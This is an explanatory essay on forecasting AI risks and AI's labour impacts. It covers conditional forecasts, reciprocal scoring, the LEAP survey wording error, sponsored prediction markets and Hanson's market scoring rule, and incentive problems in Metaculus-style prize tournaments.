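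Suppose a Senate committee is considering a law to require licences for advanced AI models. It commissions two forecasts of the chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will do $1 billion of damage by 2031. Forecasters put the chance at 34% if Congress passes the law by 2029 and 17% if it does not. The committee concludes that licences double the risk and drops the bill.

The same forecasters may believe that licences would reduce the danger. Suppose they hold these views:

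| AI progress | Chance of this | Congress passes the law | Attack with the law | Attack without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 40% | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Slow | 60% | 10% | 8% | 10% |

The law cuts the chance of an attack by a fifth whether AI progress is fast or slow. But fast progress both alarms Congress and makes attacks more likely. Progress is fast in 82% of the futures in which the law passes and in only 18% of those in which it doesn't, so the law passing is mostly a sign of fast progress. The chance of an attack would be 21% if Congress passed the law regardless of how fast AI was moving, and 26% if it never passed the law. This comparison gives the causal effect that the committee wanted.

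*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point about COVID-19 mask mandates. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths if the government mandates them, because governments are most likely to do so when many people are dying. The same problem could affect the panel's estimate that an AI catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity by 2050 has a 1% chance if AI progress is slow and a 5% chance if it is rapid. Weak regulation, for example, could cause both rapid progress and greater danger, so slowing AI down might not reduce the risk by the full four percentage points. The institute says only that such comparisons partially identify the added risk.

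One solution is to split the forecast by the shared cause, as in the table. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that ten yes-or-no causes would produce 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, which is far too many for a person but manageable for an AI forecaster. The method only works if somebody thinks of the important causes. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. A game is much simpler than a country, but researchers can check forecasts against its true causal answers.

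Karger and colleagues propose a simpler approach, asking forecasters what would happen if the policy took effect immediately and everything else stayed the same. Forecasters then need not consider Congress's motives. But the policy will not take effect immediately, so nobody can observe the outcome or score the forecasts against it.

### Refunds in conditional markets

Another problem with conditional markets is that traders have to put up money before anyone knows whether the condition will be met. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the licensing law passes and an attack follows, and nothing otherwise. In the example, the chance of both is about 12%, so the contract is worth about 12 cents. The price is low mostly because traders doubt that Congress will pass the law. A trader with no view on cyberattacks could sell the contract because she expects the bill to fail.

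A refund removes that bet. If the law doesn't pass, the market cancels all trades and returns the stakes, so traders gain or lose money only if it passes. At a price of p, the buyer's expected gain is 0.34 × (0.34 − p), where the first 0.34 is the chance that the law passes and the second is the chance of an attack if it does. (The two are almost equal by coincidence.) The expected gain is zero when p is 34 cents, so the price should settle at the conditional forecast.

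Refunds make these markets even less attractive to traders. If the price is 30 cents, a buyer who knows that the right price is 34 expects to make only about 1.4 cents, because two times out of three she gets her money back. A 4% bond would earn nearly 4 cents on the same 30 cents in three years. Alexander says prediction markets have been slow to try conditional questions partly because refunding bets is troublesome and partly because customers prefer sports. Refunds also don't correct for shared causes, so the committee would see 34% and 17% even if the market were perfectly accurate.

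### Paying forecasters to predict each other

When no outcome will settle a question, a sponsor can pay forecasters to predict each other's forecasts. In reciprocal scoring, the sponsor recruits people with strong records, splits them into two groups that can't communicate, and pays each person based on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the hope that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

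Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing may not converge on an accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same number for pandemic deaths over the next century. They could agree on 500 million after serious modelling, on 100 million after a quick search, or on zero without doing any work. In each case, none of them gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can only match her by doing it too. The method therefore relies on recruiting some people whom the others trust to be diligent.

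The researchers tested this method on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten things for the end of that month, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third for prizes drawn at random. On the main measure, where lower is better, their median scores were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34, in that order. On a second measure, which covered the full range of outcomes each person thought possible, the matching group did slightly but significantly worse than the accuracy group.

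This is good evidence that people work about as hard to predict a skilled panel as to predict the world. But the superforecasters on that panel were themselves competing for accuracy prizes. Neither group has that incentive on a question that nobody can settle, so the experiment tested an easier case than the one where a sponsor would need the method.

In a second study, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters estimated how 13 policies would change US COVID-19 deaths in 2020. The teams had no contact but ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of the deaths themselves were too low. In August 2020 the median forecast was 280,000 deaths for that year and 110,000 for the next. The actual tolls were about 379,000 in 2020 and 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021 alone. The estimated effects of the policies could still be right, and later research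 supported some of them, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the teams' agreement was no evidence that their numbers were accurate.

Rewarding agreement can also push people away from what they know. In the model, a forecaster who reports f loses α(f − θ)² for missing the truth θ and π(f − f̄)² for missing the others' average f̄. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she thinks is true and what she expects the others to say. These are the same when forecasters have no shared starting belief, as the model assumes, so she reports what she believes.

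People who forecast AI read many of the same reports, so they share beliefs. Suppose the common view and a forecaster's own research deserve equal weight, so an honest forecast gives her research half the weight. If she cares equally about the truth and the prize, and expects other forecasters to reason as she does, her best forecast gives her research only a third. If she cares only about the prize, she ignores her research and repeats the common view.

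Information known to only a few people is the most likely to be left out of forecasts. Karger and colleagues answer that if each member of a group of 50 has a 10% chance of finding some fact, the chance that everyone misses it is only 0.5%. That argument covers an obscure published article but not something known only inside an AI company. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous to prevent collusion and rewarding well-argued reasons to discourage laziness. In an anonymous survey after the second study, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

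Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend this kind of scoring in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. A sponsor could follow that advice by mixing questions that settle within a year or two with questions that never will, and choosing forecasters by their results on the questions that settle.

### Asking what a panel will say later

A sponsor can also have a panel settle the question later and ask forecasters to predict the panel's verdict. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in 2025 with scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It asked what percentage of its LEAP panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%. The institute's report presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match that scenario.

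titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows that an expert's forecast of the share of a panel that will choose a scenario can differ from the probability she gives that scenario. Suppose she thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The institute scored by squared error, so her best answer is her average expectation, 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If it had scored by absolute error, her best answer would be 20%, because she thinks the other scenarios are more likely than not.

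The panelists may not have answered the question as written. It came with more than three pages of scenario descriptions, and one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. So nobody can tell whether the 23% is a predicted share, a probability or a mixture of the two. A commenter on titotal's post also pointed out that the panel had to choose one of the three scenarios. Even the slow one included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Someone who expected less progress than that still had to choose "slow", so the share for "slow" does not show how many people expect that scenario to come true.

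The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the wording in its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts. Ezra Karger, one of its researchers, replied that the criticism had no large effect on the results because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That seems fair, though the scenario question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know.

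The defence justifies asking about votes, but not asking only about votes. Someone may answer 50% because she thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it, or because she thinks the panel will choose at random. Titotal suggests asking people directly how likely each scenario is, then which one the panel will most often choose, and then what share of the panel will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid. The institute could score the answers about the panel in 2030, and the direct question would show what each expert believed.

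## Sponsoring a prediction market

A sponsor with a clear question can list it on a prediction market and pay for trading that would not otherwise happen. On a question such as how many bookkeepers there will be in 2030, an economist who had studied the subject would find nobody to trade with without a sponsor. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) explains why she would not want to go first. An offer posted in an empty market reveals what she knows and will probably earn her nothing, and other traders hold back for the same reason. If a sponsor is prepared to lose money, traders as a group can expect to win, which gives them a reason to trade.

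### Two ways to pay

Kalshi and Polymarket match traders through an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell at stated prices. The spread is the gap between the highest buying price and the lowest selling price, and the depth is the number of contracts on offer. Trading is expensive when the spread is wide or the depth is small. According to *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts*, a sponsor can fix this in two ways.

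One way to sponsor a market is to offer both to buy and to sell, for example buying "Yes" at 48 cents and selling it at 52. If people with no special knowledge trade in both directions, the sponsor earns the 4-cent spread. But if the true chance is 70%, well-informed traders will only buy, and the sponsor loses 18 cents on average for every contract sold at 52. The sponsor is paying that money for their information, and the loss can grow large if the sponsor is slow to adjust the offers.

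The other way is to pay traders to post the offers. The sponsor deposits a sum, and the platform shares it among traders whose offers narrow the spread or add depth. Those traders bear the risk of dealing with somebody better informed, and the sponsor can't lose more than the deposit. However, the platform pays for offers near the current price whether or not that price is accurate, so a firm that knows nothing about bookkeepers can collect the money. The sponsor is paying to let knowledgeable people trade cheaply, but can't be sure that they will.

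### What the platforms offer a sponsor

Polymarket lets anyone pay traders in this way. In an example from TradeInformer's *What are Sponsor Rewards on Polymarket and how do they work?*, a sponsor deposits $1,000 with a limit of $100 a day, which pays traders for ten days. The sponsor gets nothing back. The most obvious sponsor is someone who already holds a large position in a market with little trading and wants more people to trade with, so sponsorship is not necessarily public-spirited. Van Haaster's *Polymarket Opens the Pipes* reports that the company's US platform now also lets anyone sponsor any market.

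The formula in Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* gives higher scores to offers closer to the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices. If the widest qualifying distance is 3 cents, an offer 1 cent away scores (2/3)², or 0.44 per contract, and an offer 2 cents away scores (1/3)², or 0.11. Polymarket samples the order book once a minute and divides each day's reward money in proportion to the scores. When the price is below 10% or above 90%, traders earn rewards only if they have offers on both sides. To earn rewards on a disaster priced at 2%, a trader must therefore offer to sell "Yes" for a few cents, and would lose more than 90 cents on each contract sold if the disaster happened.

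Kalshi pays for offers too, at $1 to $1,000 per market per day, under a programme that runs until January 1, 2027. Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program* makes no provision for outside sponsors. The company also holds auctions in which trading firms name the lowest payment they would accept to keep prices posted. In June 2026, the list in Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* included New York weather, oil and music streams, but nothing on AI. In April, Polymarket was paying out more than $5 million of its own money on sports and video-game contests. The platforms fund markets that already attract their customers, so a sponsor of AI questions will probably have to provide all the money.

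*CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026) reports that on August 12 CFTC staff signalled closer scrutiny of the incentive programmes that exchanges file for event contracts.

The best-documented case of sponsorship is on Polymarket, where somebody added about $70,000 in rewards on February 17, 2026, to the market on whether Jesus Christ would return before 2027. Telonex, a company that sells trading data, compared the order book before and after in *How Sponsored Liquidity Rewards Rewired Polymarket's Jesus Market*. Depth rose 15-fold, and the number of traders posting offers rose from 302 to 639 within two days. The share of the time that the market could fill a $100,000 order for "Yes" rose from 4% to 100%.

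Yet "Yes" cost around 3 or 4 cents, which few people would defend as a probability. At that price, a bet against the Second Coming returned about 4% a year, roughly what a bond would pay, so sceptics had little reason to push the price lower. The $70,000 made the market much deeper, but there is no sign that it made the price more accurate.

### Hanson's rule, step by step

Robin Hanson's design lets people trade without needing offers from others. In *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (2007), he starts from the logarithmic score, which a sponsor could use to pay a single forecaster, and lets anyone replace the current forecast with a new one. The newcomer receives the score for the new forecast and pays the score for the old one. Because each forecaster pays off the one before, the sponsor's total cost depends only on the first and last forecasts,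 however many people take part.

Chen and Pennock show how a computer program can run the same rule as a market. Let y and n be the numbers of "Yes" and "No" contracts that traders hold, each paying $1 if it wins. The sponsor chooses an amount b, in dollars. The program keeps track of the cost function

C = b × ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next "Yes" contract is the rate at which C rises as y rises:

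p = e^(y/b) ÷ (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)).

When the market opens, y and n are both zero, so the price is 50% and C is b × ln 2. Each "Yes" purchase raises the price slightly. The larger b is, the more contracts it takes to move the price, so b sets the market's depth.

The sponsor loses most when the event becomes certain and traders buy "Yes" until the price is almost $1. By then C is almost equal to y. Traders have paid y − b × ln 2 and will collect y, so the sponsor loses b × ln 2. With b at $10,000, the loss is $6,931, and the sponsor knows this limit before the market opens.

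Suppose an economist knows that the true chance is 80%. She buys 13,863 "Yes" contracts for $9,163, an average of 66 cents each, which takes the price from 50% to 80%. If the event happens, she makes $4,700. If it doesn't, she loses the $9,163. On average she makes

0.8 × $4,700 − 0.2 × $9,163 = $1,927.

She would gain less by stopping before the price reached 80 cents, because the next contract would still cost less than it was worth to her, and she would overpay by buying beyond that point. She therefore does best by moving the price to match her belief, if she can afford the stake and doesn't mind the risk.

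That link between accuracy and profit is special to this kind of market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* explains that in other designs, a forecaster's expected profit need not match her edge in accuracy. On leaderboards that turn AI systems' forecasts into trades, every system lost money, although several had better accuracy scores than the market. A sponsor who adds rewards to an order book can't assume that the most accurate forecasters will earn the most.

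The rule does give traders a reason to hide what they know. If the economist has only $3,567 to spend, she can move the price to 65%, which earns her about 72% of the $1,927. The rest goes to whoever moves the price to 80%. By keeping her evidence private, she can return later to earn that money herself instead of losing it to another trader. The sponsor could offer a separate prize for written explanations, but she might not submit one until she had finished trading.

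Hanson's rule is also attractive for conditional forecasts. Ten separate yes-or-no questions with b at $10,000 would cost the sponsor at most $69,315. One joint market on all 1,024 combinations of answers has the same maximum cost, and it would also give conditional forecasts for any pair of questions, such as the chance of a cyberattack if Congress passes a licensing law. But computing the prices quickly becomes impractical as questions are added. *LOPMM* (Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath, 2026) proposes a shortcut that shares information between small combinations. In a replay of Kalshi bets on 83 basketball games, a separate market for each combination would have lost $174,050, while the paper's design roughly broke even.

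Neither big platform posts prices by Hanson's formula itself, because federal rules bar US exchanges from taking a side in any trade. Outside firms take the other side of customers' trades instead, so a sponsor could in principle hire one to post prices by the formula.

### Rare disasters

The reward shrinks when the probabilities are small. Suppose a market prices some AI accident at 2%, and a trader has worked out that the true chance is 1%. With b still at $10,000, she can correct the price by buying 7,033 "No" contracts for $6,931. (This matches the sponsor's worst loss only because both calculations use the logarithm of 2.) She has a 99% chance of making about $102 and a 1% chance of losing her whole stake, so she expects to make $31, which would hardly pay for an hour of research.

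Correcting the forecast probability of an accident from 2% to a true 1% improves the expected Brier score by 0.01², or 0.0001, compared with 0.09 for a correction from 50% to a true 80%. But if the accident would cost $10 billion, the 2% and 1% estimates differ by $100 million in expected losses. A ministry might care a lot about a correction that barely changes the score.

A larger subsidy doesn't solve this, because doubling b doubles both the trader's expected profit and her stake, so her return stays at 0.45%. A 4% bond earns that in about six weeks, so locking up her money also deters her unless the platform pays interest on stakes. According to Polymarket Guide's *Rewards*, Polymarket pays interest only in selected markets and can change the rate.

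Chen and Pennock describe a different formula, based on logarithmic utility, that would help somewhat because it is deeper near 0% and 100% and shallower in the middle. This table compares it with Hanson's rule and with a rule based on the Brier score. All three markets open at 50%, and the sponsor can lose at most $6,931 in each.

| Rule | Expected profit, 50% to a true 80% | Expected profit, 2% to a true 1% |
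|---|---|---|
| Brier (quadratic) | $2,495 | $3 |
| Hanson (logarithmic) | $1,927 | $31 |
| Logarithmic utility | $1,386 | $86 |

Chen and Pennock prove that if two rules have the same worst-case loss, neither can be deeper than the other at every price. A sponsor who wants careful forecasts of rare events therefore has to accept cruder forecasts of more likely ones. Even the best of the three rules pays $86.

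The problem is worst for traders who think a small risk is overstated. But someone who finds that a 1% risk is really 10% expects to make $1,445 under Hanson's rule, so a subsidised market could still help detect dangers that people underrate.

The opening price also affects the sponsor's costs. If the sponsor opens a market on a rare accident at 50%, traders expect to collect about $6,340 for moving the price to 2%, even though everyone may have known that the chance was about that low. Hanson advises opening at the sponsor's own best guess. But opening at 2% raises the sponsor's maximum loss to b × ln(1/0.02), or $39,120, which the sponsor would lose only if the accident happens.

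This is also the most that somebody could take from the sponsor by buying "Yes" and causing the accident. This fear helped get a Pentagon forecasting market cancelled in 2003. The objection seems weak at this scale, because a person able to do $10 billion of damage could probably make more money from it in other ways. The Diff, a finance newsletter, adds that a trader who bids up a disaster contract also gives a public warning, and that people talk about engineered outcomes far more often than they occur. The danger grows with the subsidy, though.

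Tampering with the evidence used to settle a market is usually easier than causing the event. In *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026), Emile Servan-Schreiber, who has run prediction markets for 25 years, lists manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists among the recent scandals. A sponsor of a disaster market should avoid a settlement rule that depends on one sensor or one reporter's story.

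### Two proposals and an unknown price

In 2026, *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience* suggested putting 100 questions about the future of AI on Polymarket, each with $1 million of liquidity. The hope is that public bets would force both pundits who dismiss AI and its cheerleaders to adjust their views sooner. But the essay expresses doubt that this is the most efficient use of $100 million and favors giving smaller sums to particular forecasting groups.

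Under Hanson's rule, a sponsor willing to lose at most $1 million on a question that opens at 50% would set b at about $1.44 million. An expert who corrected the price from 2% to a true 1% would then expect to earn about $4,500, enough to pay for several days of work, but would have to stake $1 million to do so. If the sponsor instead spent the $1 million on order book rewards over five years, it would pay about $550 a day.

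The essay also proposes that donors commit money in advance, to be released when a trusted forecast passes a threshold such as 5%. If that forecast were a market price, people with a stake in the decision could try to manipulate it. In the market with b at $10,000, raising the price from 2%, the true probability, to 5% would cost them only $121 on average. With $1 million behind the question, it would cost about $17,500, which is still a small sum if it releases $100 million. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back, but only if they had enough money and were paying attention.

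*We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that AI companies and donors fund markets on jobs and AI capabilities, and argues that an initial subsidy could attract enough trading for a market to continue without help. A reader commented that a few big sponsors with similar views could produce a price that looks confident but reflects no new information. Sponsors of an automated market affect its price only by setting the opening price and b, so their opinions shouldn't matter once people trade. If few people trade, though, the commenter is right, because the price would simply be the sponsors' opening guess, and a large b would make it expensive to move. Sponsors also choose the questions, and the 2026 essay on AI resilience warns that leading questions can turn forecasting into propaganda.

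The economists Andrey Fradkin and Ezra Karger have asked for $250,000 for a four-month pilot to work out the details of prediction markets on AI's economic impacts. A main aim of the pilot is to estimate how much subsidy the markets would need. The full project would cost about $10 million, according to Manifund's *Well-Capitalized Prediction Markets for Measuring AI's Economic Impacts*. Nobody had offered any money by August 2026.

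Nobody knows how much accuracy a given subsidy buys. A small market can do well and a busy one can get prices wrong, although Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) takes it as established that more bettors make a market more accurate. The first Iowa election market, in 1988, had about 200 traders with bets capped at $500, and according to CNN it predicted George H.W. Bush's share of the vote almost exactly. jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets* summarizes 72 million Kalshi trades and shows that contracts priced at 5 cents won only 4.18% of the time, so prices for unlikely outcomes were too high even with billions of dollars of trading.

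Two 2026 simulations reach different conclusions about adding liquidity. In *The Market Is the Reward*, perfect liquidity improved the simulated market's overall score by 0.37 when the researchers introduced it first, while better information introduced first added 0.09. When they introduced each one last, liquidity added nothing and information added 0.33. Traders' knowledge can't move a price until they can trade on it cheaply, but money spent on liquidity after that point is wasted. *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, which also uses artificial data, predicts that extra liquidity will make trading cheaper and smoother before it noticeably improves forecasts. A sponsor could learn more by listing many similar questions, giving them different subsidies at random and comparing their Brier scores.

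Some AI questions may attract money without donors. The payments news company PYMNTS and the trading platform Crypto.com announced more than 20 contracts on AI's use and effects, with trading to begin in September 2026. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, the contracts settle on PYMNTS data, including a monthly survey of 4,000 American consumers. Traders cannot change what respondents did the previous month, but the contracts depend on PYMNTS continuing to publish the data, and its staff could see the results before traders do.

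Insiders are a problem for any AI market, even though they make prices more accurate. In January 2026, someone apparently with inside knowledge bet more than $30,000 on the fall of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro just before a secret US raid, and won over $400,000, according to Fortune (2026). But a sponsor of a market on AI accidents would be paying company staff to break confidentiality, and ordinary traders would be wary of trading with them. The Diff observes that firms post fewer offers when the other side may know something they don't, so a sponsor's rewards would also attract fewer offers if insiders were trading.

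Fradkin and Karger are considering a ban on trading by staff at leading AI companies. The ban would exclude little useful information from a market on bookkeeper employment in 2030, since no AI engineer knows that figure. It would exclude much more from a market on whether a company has lost control of a model, because the staff may be the only people who know.

### Does the money have to be real?

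In 2003, Servan-Schreiber ran a play-money market called NewsFutures, which gave small cash prizes to its best traders. The economist Justin Wolfers bet him that real money would forecast better. With the computer scientist David Pennock, they compared NewsFutures with TradeSports, a real-money market, on more than 200 American football games. They also entered both markets in a contest against 1,947 individual forecasters, and the play-money market finished sixth and the real-money market eighth.

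Servan-Schreiber has since run Hypermind, a play-money market on geopolitics that pays $5,000 a year in prizes. He reports that its forecasts of four political upsets in 2016 and 2017 were on average 16% better than those of PredictIt and 17% better than those of Betfair, two real-money markets. But he has a business interest in the result, and four events is a very small sample. The football test is more convincing because a sceptic took part. It shows that small prizes were enough when the information was already public, though a gap of two places in one season doesn't show that play money is better.

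His explanation is that all players start with the same amount, so they can gain influence only by being right repeatedly, whereas a rich trader with poor judgment can move a real-money price. Equal starting amounts also limit someone who has discovered something important, because she can't stake more than the points she has. Football forecasters also have plenty of free statistics, but a good forecast of bookkeeping jobs may take weeks of modelling, which a share of $5,000 won't pay for.

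Play money still looks like the better first experiment. The $250,000 that Fradkin and Karger want for planning would cover Hypermind's prizes for 50 years, excluding the cost of running the site. Play money also removes most of the reward for causing harm or leaking secrets, but it doesn't make distant questions attractive, because players competing for this year's prizes have little reason to tie up their points until 2050.

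## Prize tournaments and paid panels

A sponsor can also pay forecasters directly, without a market, by awarding prizes to the most accurate or paying a fee to everyone who answers. Prizes give people a reason to be accurate, but a badly designed prize makes dishonest forecasts the best way to win. A fee removes the incentive to be dishonest, but also much of the incentive to try hard. Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute, which run the AI projects compared below, both use a mix of prizes and fees.

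### How a single prize rewards dishonesty

Suppose ten people compete for one prize by forecasting whether an AI model will reach a set score on a test this year. The best Brier score wins, and a random draw settles ties. All ten believe the chance is 80%. If they all forecast 80%, each has a one in ten chance of the prize. If one of them forecasts 100%, she wins alone whenever the event happens, so by her own estimate she has an 80% chance of the prize.

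Suppose ten forecasters all think an event is 80% likely, and a single prize goes to whoever is closest to the outcome. If nine of them say 80%, the tenth can win 80% of the time by saying 81%, because she only has to be closer than the others. But then somebody else can say 82%, and the forecasts climb until they reach 100%. If all ten say 100%, each is back to one chance in ten, and anyone who switches to 0% wins alone 20% of the time. Nobody gains by switching once eight people say 100% and two say 0%, when each again has a one in ten chance. Somebody who honestly said 80% would then never win, since one of the extreme forecasts would always be closer.

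*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. In an equilibrium, no forecaster would gain by changing only their own forecast. When enough forecasters share the same beliefs, each of them answers either 0% or 100% in every equilibrium. As the number of forecasters grows, the share answering 100% approaches the true probability. A sponsor who averaged the ten answers in the example would get 80%, the correct probability.

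The average doesn't help with rare disasters, though. Suppose the ten believe that some AI accident has a 1% chance. If all of them say 0%, each has a 10% chance of the prize, while anyone who says more than 0% wins only if the accident happens, which is a 1% chance. So all ten say 0%, and the sponsor concludes that there is no risk. Saying 100% would improve a forecaster's chance of winning only if the contest had more than 100 entrants.

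The problem also arises when forecasters disagree. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and her rival believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 20% likely. If she instead reports anything above 90%, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks is 80% likely.

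Andrew Landgraf did this when he won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. According to Witkowski and colleagues, he modelled both the games and the entries his rivals were likely to submit, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. This made sense for him, but it gave the organisers a forecast designed to beat other forecasts.

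Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly the best choice. They propose a lottery in which a forecaster's chance of winning rises with her own score and falls with the others' average score. In the example with ten people at 80%, someone who says 100% would have a 10.4% chance of the prize if the event happened and 6.4% if it didn't. Her overall chance would be 9.6%, compared with 10% if she were honest.

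Even a perfect forecaster could never have more than a 20% chance of winning a lottery among ten entrants, which makes the contest hard to advertise. A second version holds a separate lottery on each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. With enough questions, it almost always finds the best forecaster. However, it guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question wouldn't change anyone's forecast on another. Questions about AI rarely meet that condition, because many of them depend on how fast the technology improves.

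### More questions and smoother payouts

The simplest remedy is to ask more questions, because a forecaster who exaggerates on all of them will usually lose to one who doesn't. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated contests between 30 ordinary forecasters and one who knew the true odds. With only five questions, the one who knew the odds finished in the top three 13.5% of the time by answering honestly, barely better than luck. Distorting one answer raised that to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In contests with more than about ten questions, distorting an answer helped much less.

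Metaculus also spreads the money among more people. It gives each forecaster a Peer score on every question, which compares their logarithmic score with the average of everyone else's. It adds up each person's Peer scores, drops anyone whose total is negative and divides the prize money in proportion to the squares of the remaining totals. Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* gives an example in which five people compete for $1,000 over 30 questions. An excellent forecaster scores 1,200 points and receives $762, an equally good one who joined halfway through scores 600 and receives $190, and a fairly good one scores 300 and receives $48. The other two get nothing.

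The squaring is a compromise. According to Sylvain, in *New Tournament Scoring*, payouts proportional to the totals gave everybody a tiny share, while the earlier formula sometimes gave one person more than 90% of the pool. When Metaculus applied the squared formula to its past tournaments, the best forecaster's average share fell from 41% to 21%, and the combined share of the top ten rose from 61% to 73%.

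Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes the result as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. With too few, squaring scores still rewards gambling. Suppose a forecaster can either finish with 300 points for certain or take a gamble with equal odds of 0 and 600, which also averages 300. Because 600 points earn about four times as much money as 300, gambling roughly doubles her expected prize.

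Such a gamble is easy to find when many questions share a cause. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) uses the example of a US election. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners on every question the election affects, while someone who wants to come first picks a winner and answers them all as if that result were certain. The paper reports that the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest admitted to arranging answers to maximise the chance of winning. A contestant on AI questions could likewise assume rapid progress throughout. Metaculus can give less weight to closely related questions, but their outcomes will still be correlated.

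Contests also discourage people from explaining their forecasts, because a good explanation helps rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the ten highest-ranked forecasters on Metaculus commented on about a fifth of their questions or fewer. One top forecaster told them that prizes had led to fewer comments. Copying is also a problem because the crowd's median forecast beats most individual forecasters in it. Metaculus hides that median for the first part of many tournament questions and can give extra weight to forecasts made while it is hidden.

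### Disasters that could happen any day

A question about whether an AI disaster will happen by 2035 settles early if the disaster happens, and otherwise only at the deadline. In 2021, Sempere and Lawsen found a flaw in how Good Judgment Open scored such questions. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and the question otherwise settles as "no" after a year. If the event happened, the forecast from those two weeks made up the whole score, but if it didn't, that forecast made up only a twenty-sixth. A forecaster who believed the chance was 10% therefore got the best expected score by forecasting 74% for those two weeks. Metaculus avoids this by scoring each day left after an early settlement as zero, so that every day has the same weight.

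Impatience can distort forecasts even when the scoring is correct. Sempere and Lawsen quote a leading forecaster who wrote, under a question about antitrust lawsuits, that a "yes" would bring a lot of points, while a "no" was probably five years off, by which time the points would hardly matter. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, work out what this does to a forecast. Let p be the true chance of an event that will happen soon or not at all, and suppose the forecaster values a reward paid soon 1 + r times as much as one paid at the deadline. Under a Brier score, her best forecast is

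(p + pr) ÷ (1 + pr).

If p is 20% and she values the early reward one and a half times as much, she should say 27%.

Hoga and Lehmann then checked about 2,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. When forecasters said 25%, events with a fixed date happened 23.2% of the time, but events that could happen any day before a deadline happened only 17.1% of the time. The gap remained after the researchers balanced the topics and compared each of 202 forecasters with themselves. They attribute it to impatience, though the data can't fully rule out other reasons people might overrate the chance of sudden, dramatic events. Nearly every question about an AI disaster is about an event that could happen any day before a deadline, so a sponsor should suspect that contest forecasts of such disasters are somewhat too high.

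One remedy is to pay all forecasters on the same date, whatever the outcome. Cash prizes on Metaculus already work this way, and Hoga and Lehmann expect them to reduce the distortion. But forecasters may then have to wait many years for the prize.

### $35,000 for 93 questions about jobs

In April 2026, Metaculus opened a tournament on how AI will change work in the United States. Its questions cover employment in particular occupations, wages, graduate unemployment and the use of AI at work, which are the dull long-range subjects that commercial markets leave alone. christian (2026), in *Labor Automation Tournament*, lists three prize pools:

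| Pool | Amount | Paid in |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful comments posted before September 2026 | $5,000 | By November 2026 |
| Accuracy on questions closing by the end of 2030 | $10,000 | 2031 |
| Accuracy on questions settling after 2031 | $20,000 | 2036 |

The comment prize rewards forecasters for sharing their reasoning, which accuracy prizes discourage. Judges choose the eight winners by the quality of their reasoning and the number of their comments, not by whether their forecasts come true.

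The accuracy prizes are small for the work. If the best forecaster wins 21% of each pool, the average in Metaculus's test of past tournaments, she will receive $2,100 in 2031 and $4,200 in 2036. At 4% interest, that is worth about $4,600 today, or roughly $50 a question for up to ten years of updating. Almost all other forecasters will earn far less. Metaculus says its forecasters mainly want to be right, learn about the world, contribute to something useful and have fun, so a sponsor of this kind of tournament depends heavily on volunteers.

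Metaculus pays five Pro Forecasters to answer the questions in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* and requires them to give their reasons. According to the hub's page, Metaculus picks Pros from its top scorers, who must have forecast on at least 75 settled questions and have a history of clear comments. The page doesn't list their fees, so the full cost of the forecasts is unknown.

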